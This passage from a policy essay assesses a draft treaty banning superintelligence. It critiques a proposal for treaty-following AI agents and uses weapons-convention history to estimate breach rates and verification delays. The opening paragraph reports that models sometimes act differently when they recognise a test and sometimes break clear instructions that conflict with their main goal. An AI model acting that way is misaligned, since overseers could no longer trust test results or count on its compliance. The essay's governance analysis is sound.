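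An agent that understands the treaty must also obey it under pressure. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, and sometimes break clear instructions that conflict with their main goal. Even rare failures would add up. If a government ran 100,000 agents and each made 100 decisions a day that might affect the treaty, an error rate of one in a million would produce ten wrong decisions every day. That could be acceptable for export paperwork, but it would be hard to accept for a ban on building superintelligence.

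Other governments would also need proof that every agent in the scheme was following the treaty and that nobody had changed the agents later. A government that intends to cheat will not choose an agent that refuses to help. It could also send forbidden work to a department whose agents were exempt, or give it to people. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognize the loophole of exempt departments and the difficulty of checking which instructions an agent is running on. Solving these problems might take the same access to government computers that the proposal was meant to reduce.

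Maas and Olasunkanmi limit their proposal to agents that states deploy, so it doesn't cover a company that trains a dangerous model. Such agents also fit poorly with the MIRI draft, which calls for a halt because nobody has solved alignment. Treaty-following agents depend on solving part of that problem first. They are better suited to narrower agreements, such as a promise not to use AI to attack power grids, where a mistake would be serious but recoverable.

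### When a single breach is too many

A treaty that must prevent every breach has to be judged by the members capable of one, because most parties to a weapons ban never had the weapons or the means to make them. The record of the capable states is much worse than the average. One of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention ran a vast illegal programme, and at least two of the eight states that declared chemical weapons kept others hidden. There are too few cases to calculate a reliable rate, but the rate is nowhere near as low as the one per cent a year that was already enough to make a breach likely among ten capable states.

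Even a perfect record would not rule out a high risk of a future attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose ten states able to build it went twenty years without an attempt, a total of 200 state-years. By a common statistical rule of thumb, each state's yearly chance of an attempt could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt in the next twenty years would be 1 − 0.985^200, or about 95 per cent.

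Discovery was also slow. The Soviet programme lasted about seventeen years after ratification, Libya hid its shells for seven, and Syria's hidden sites stayed closed for eleven. A change of government led to disclosure in all three cases, though Pasechnik had already revealed much of the Soviet programme and inspectors had long doubted Syria's declaration. If the MIRI draft's premise is right, any response that waits for discovery would come too late, so the treaty would have to prevent cheats from getting the necessary chips in the first place.

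The chemical convention is somewhat encouraging, because its inspectors did account for the material that governments declared. Inspectors could probably do much the same for chips in declared data centres. Advanced chips are also far harder to make than mustard gas, so a government would have more trouble building a secret supply, and the older cases may be too pessimistic a guide. But chips that a government had hidden before the first declaration would present the same problem as Libya's undeclared shells.

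A strict treaty would also have to allow for parties that miss deadlines in good faith. The United States missed the final deadline for destroying its chemical weapons by eleven years, and other governments could tolerate the delay because they could see the stock shrinking. The MIRI draft gives its parties 120 days to register and move their chips, and some would certainly be late for ordinary reasons. If governments suspected every late party of building superintelligence, they would face many false alarms, and the draft lets any of them use force in response to an alarm it finds credible. Providing money and engineers to help with the move would reduce the number of alarms, and an automatic order to switch off unregistered chips would give the other parties a response short of an attack.
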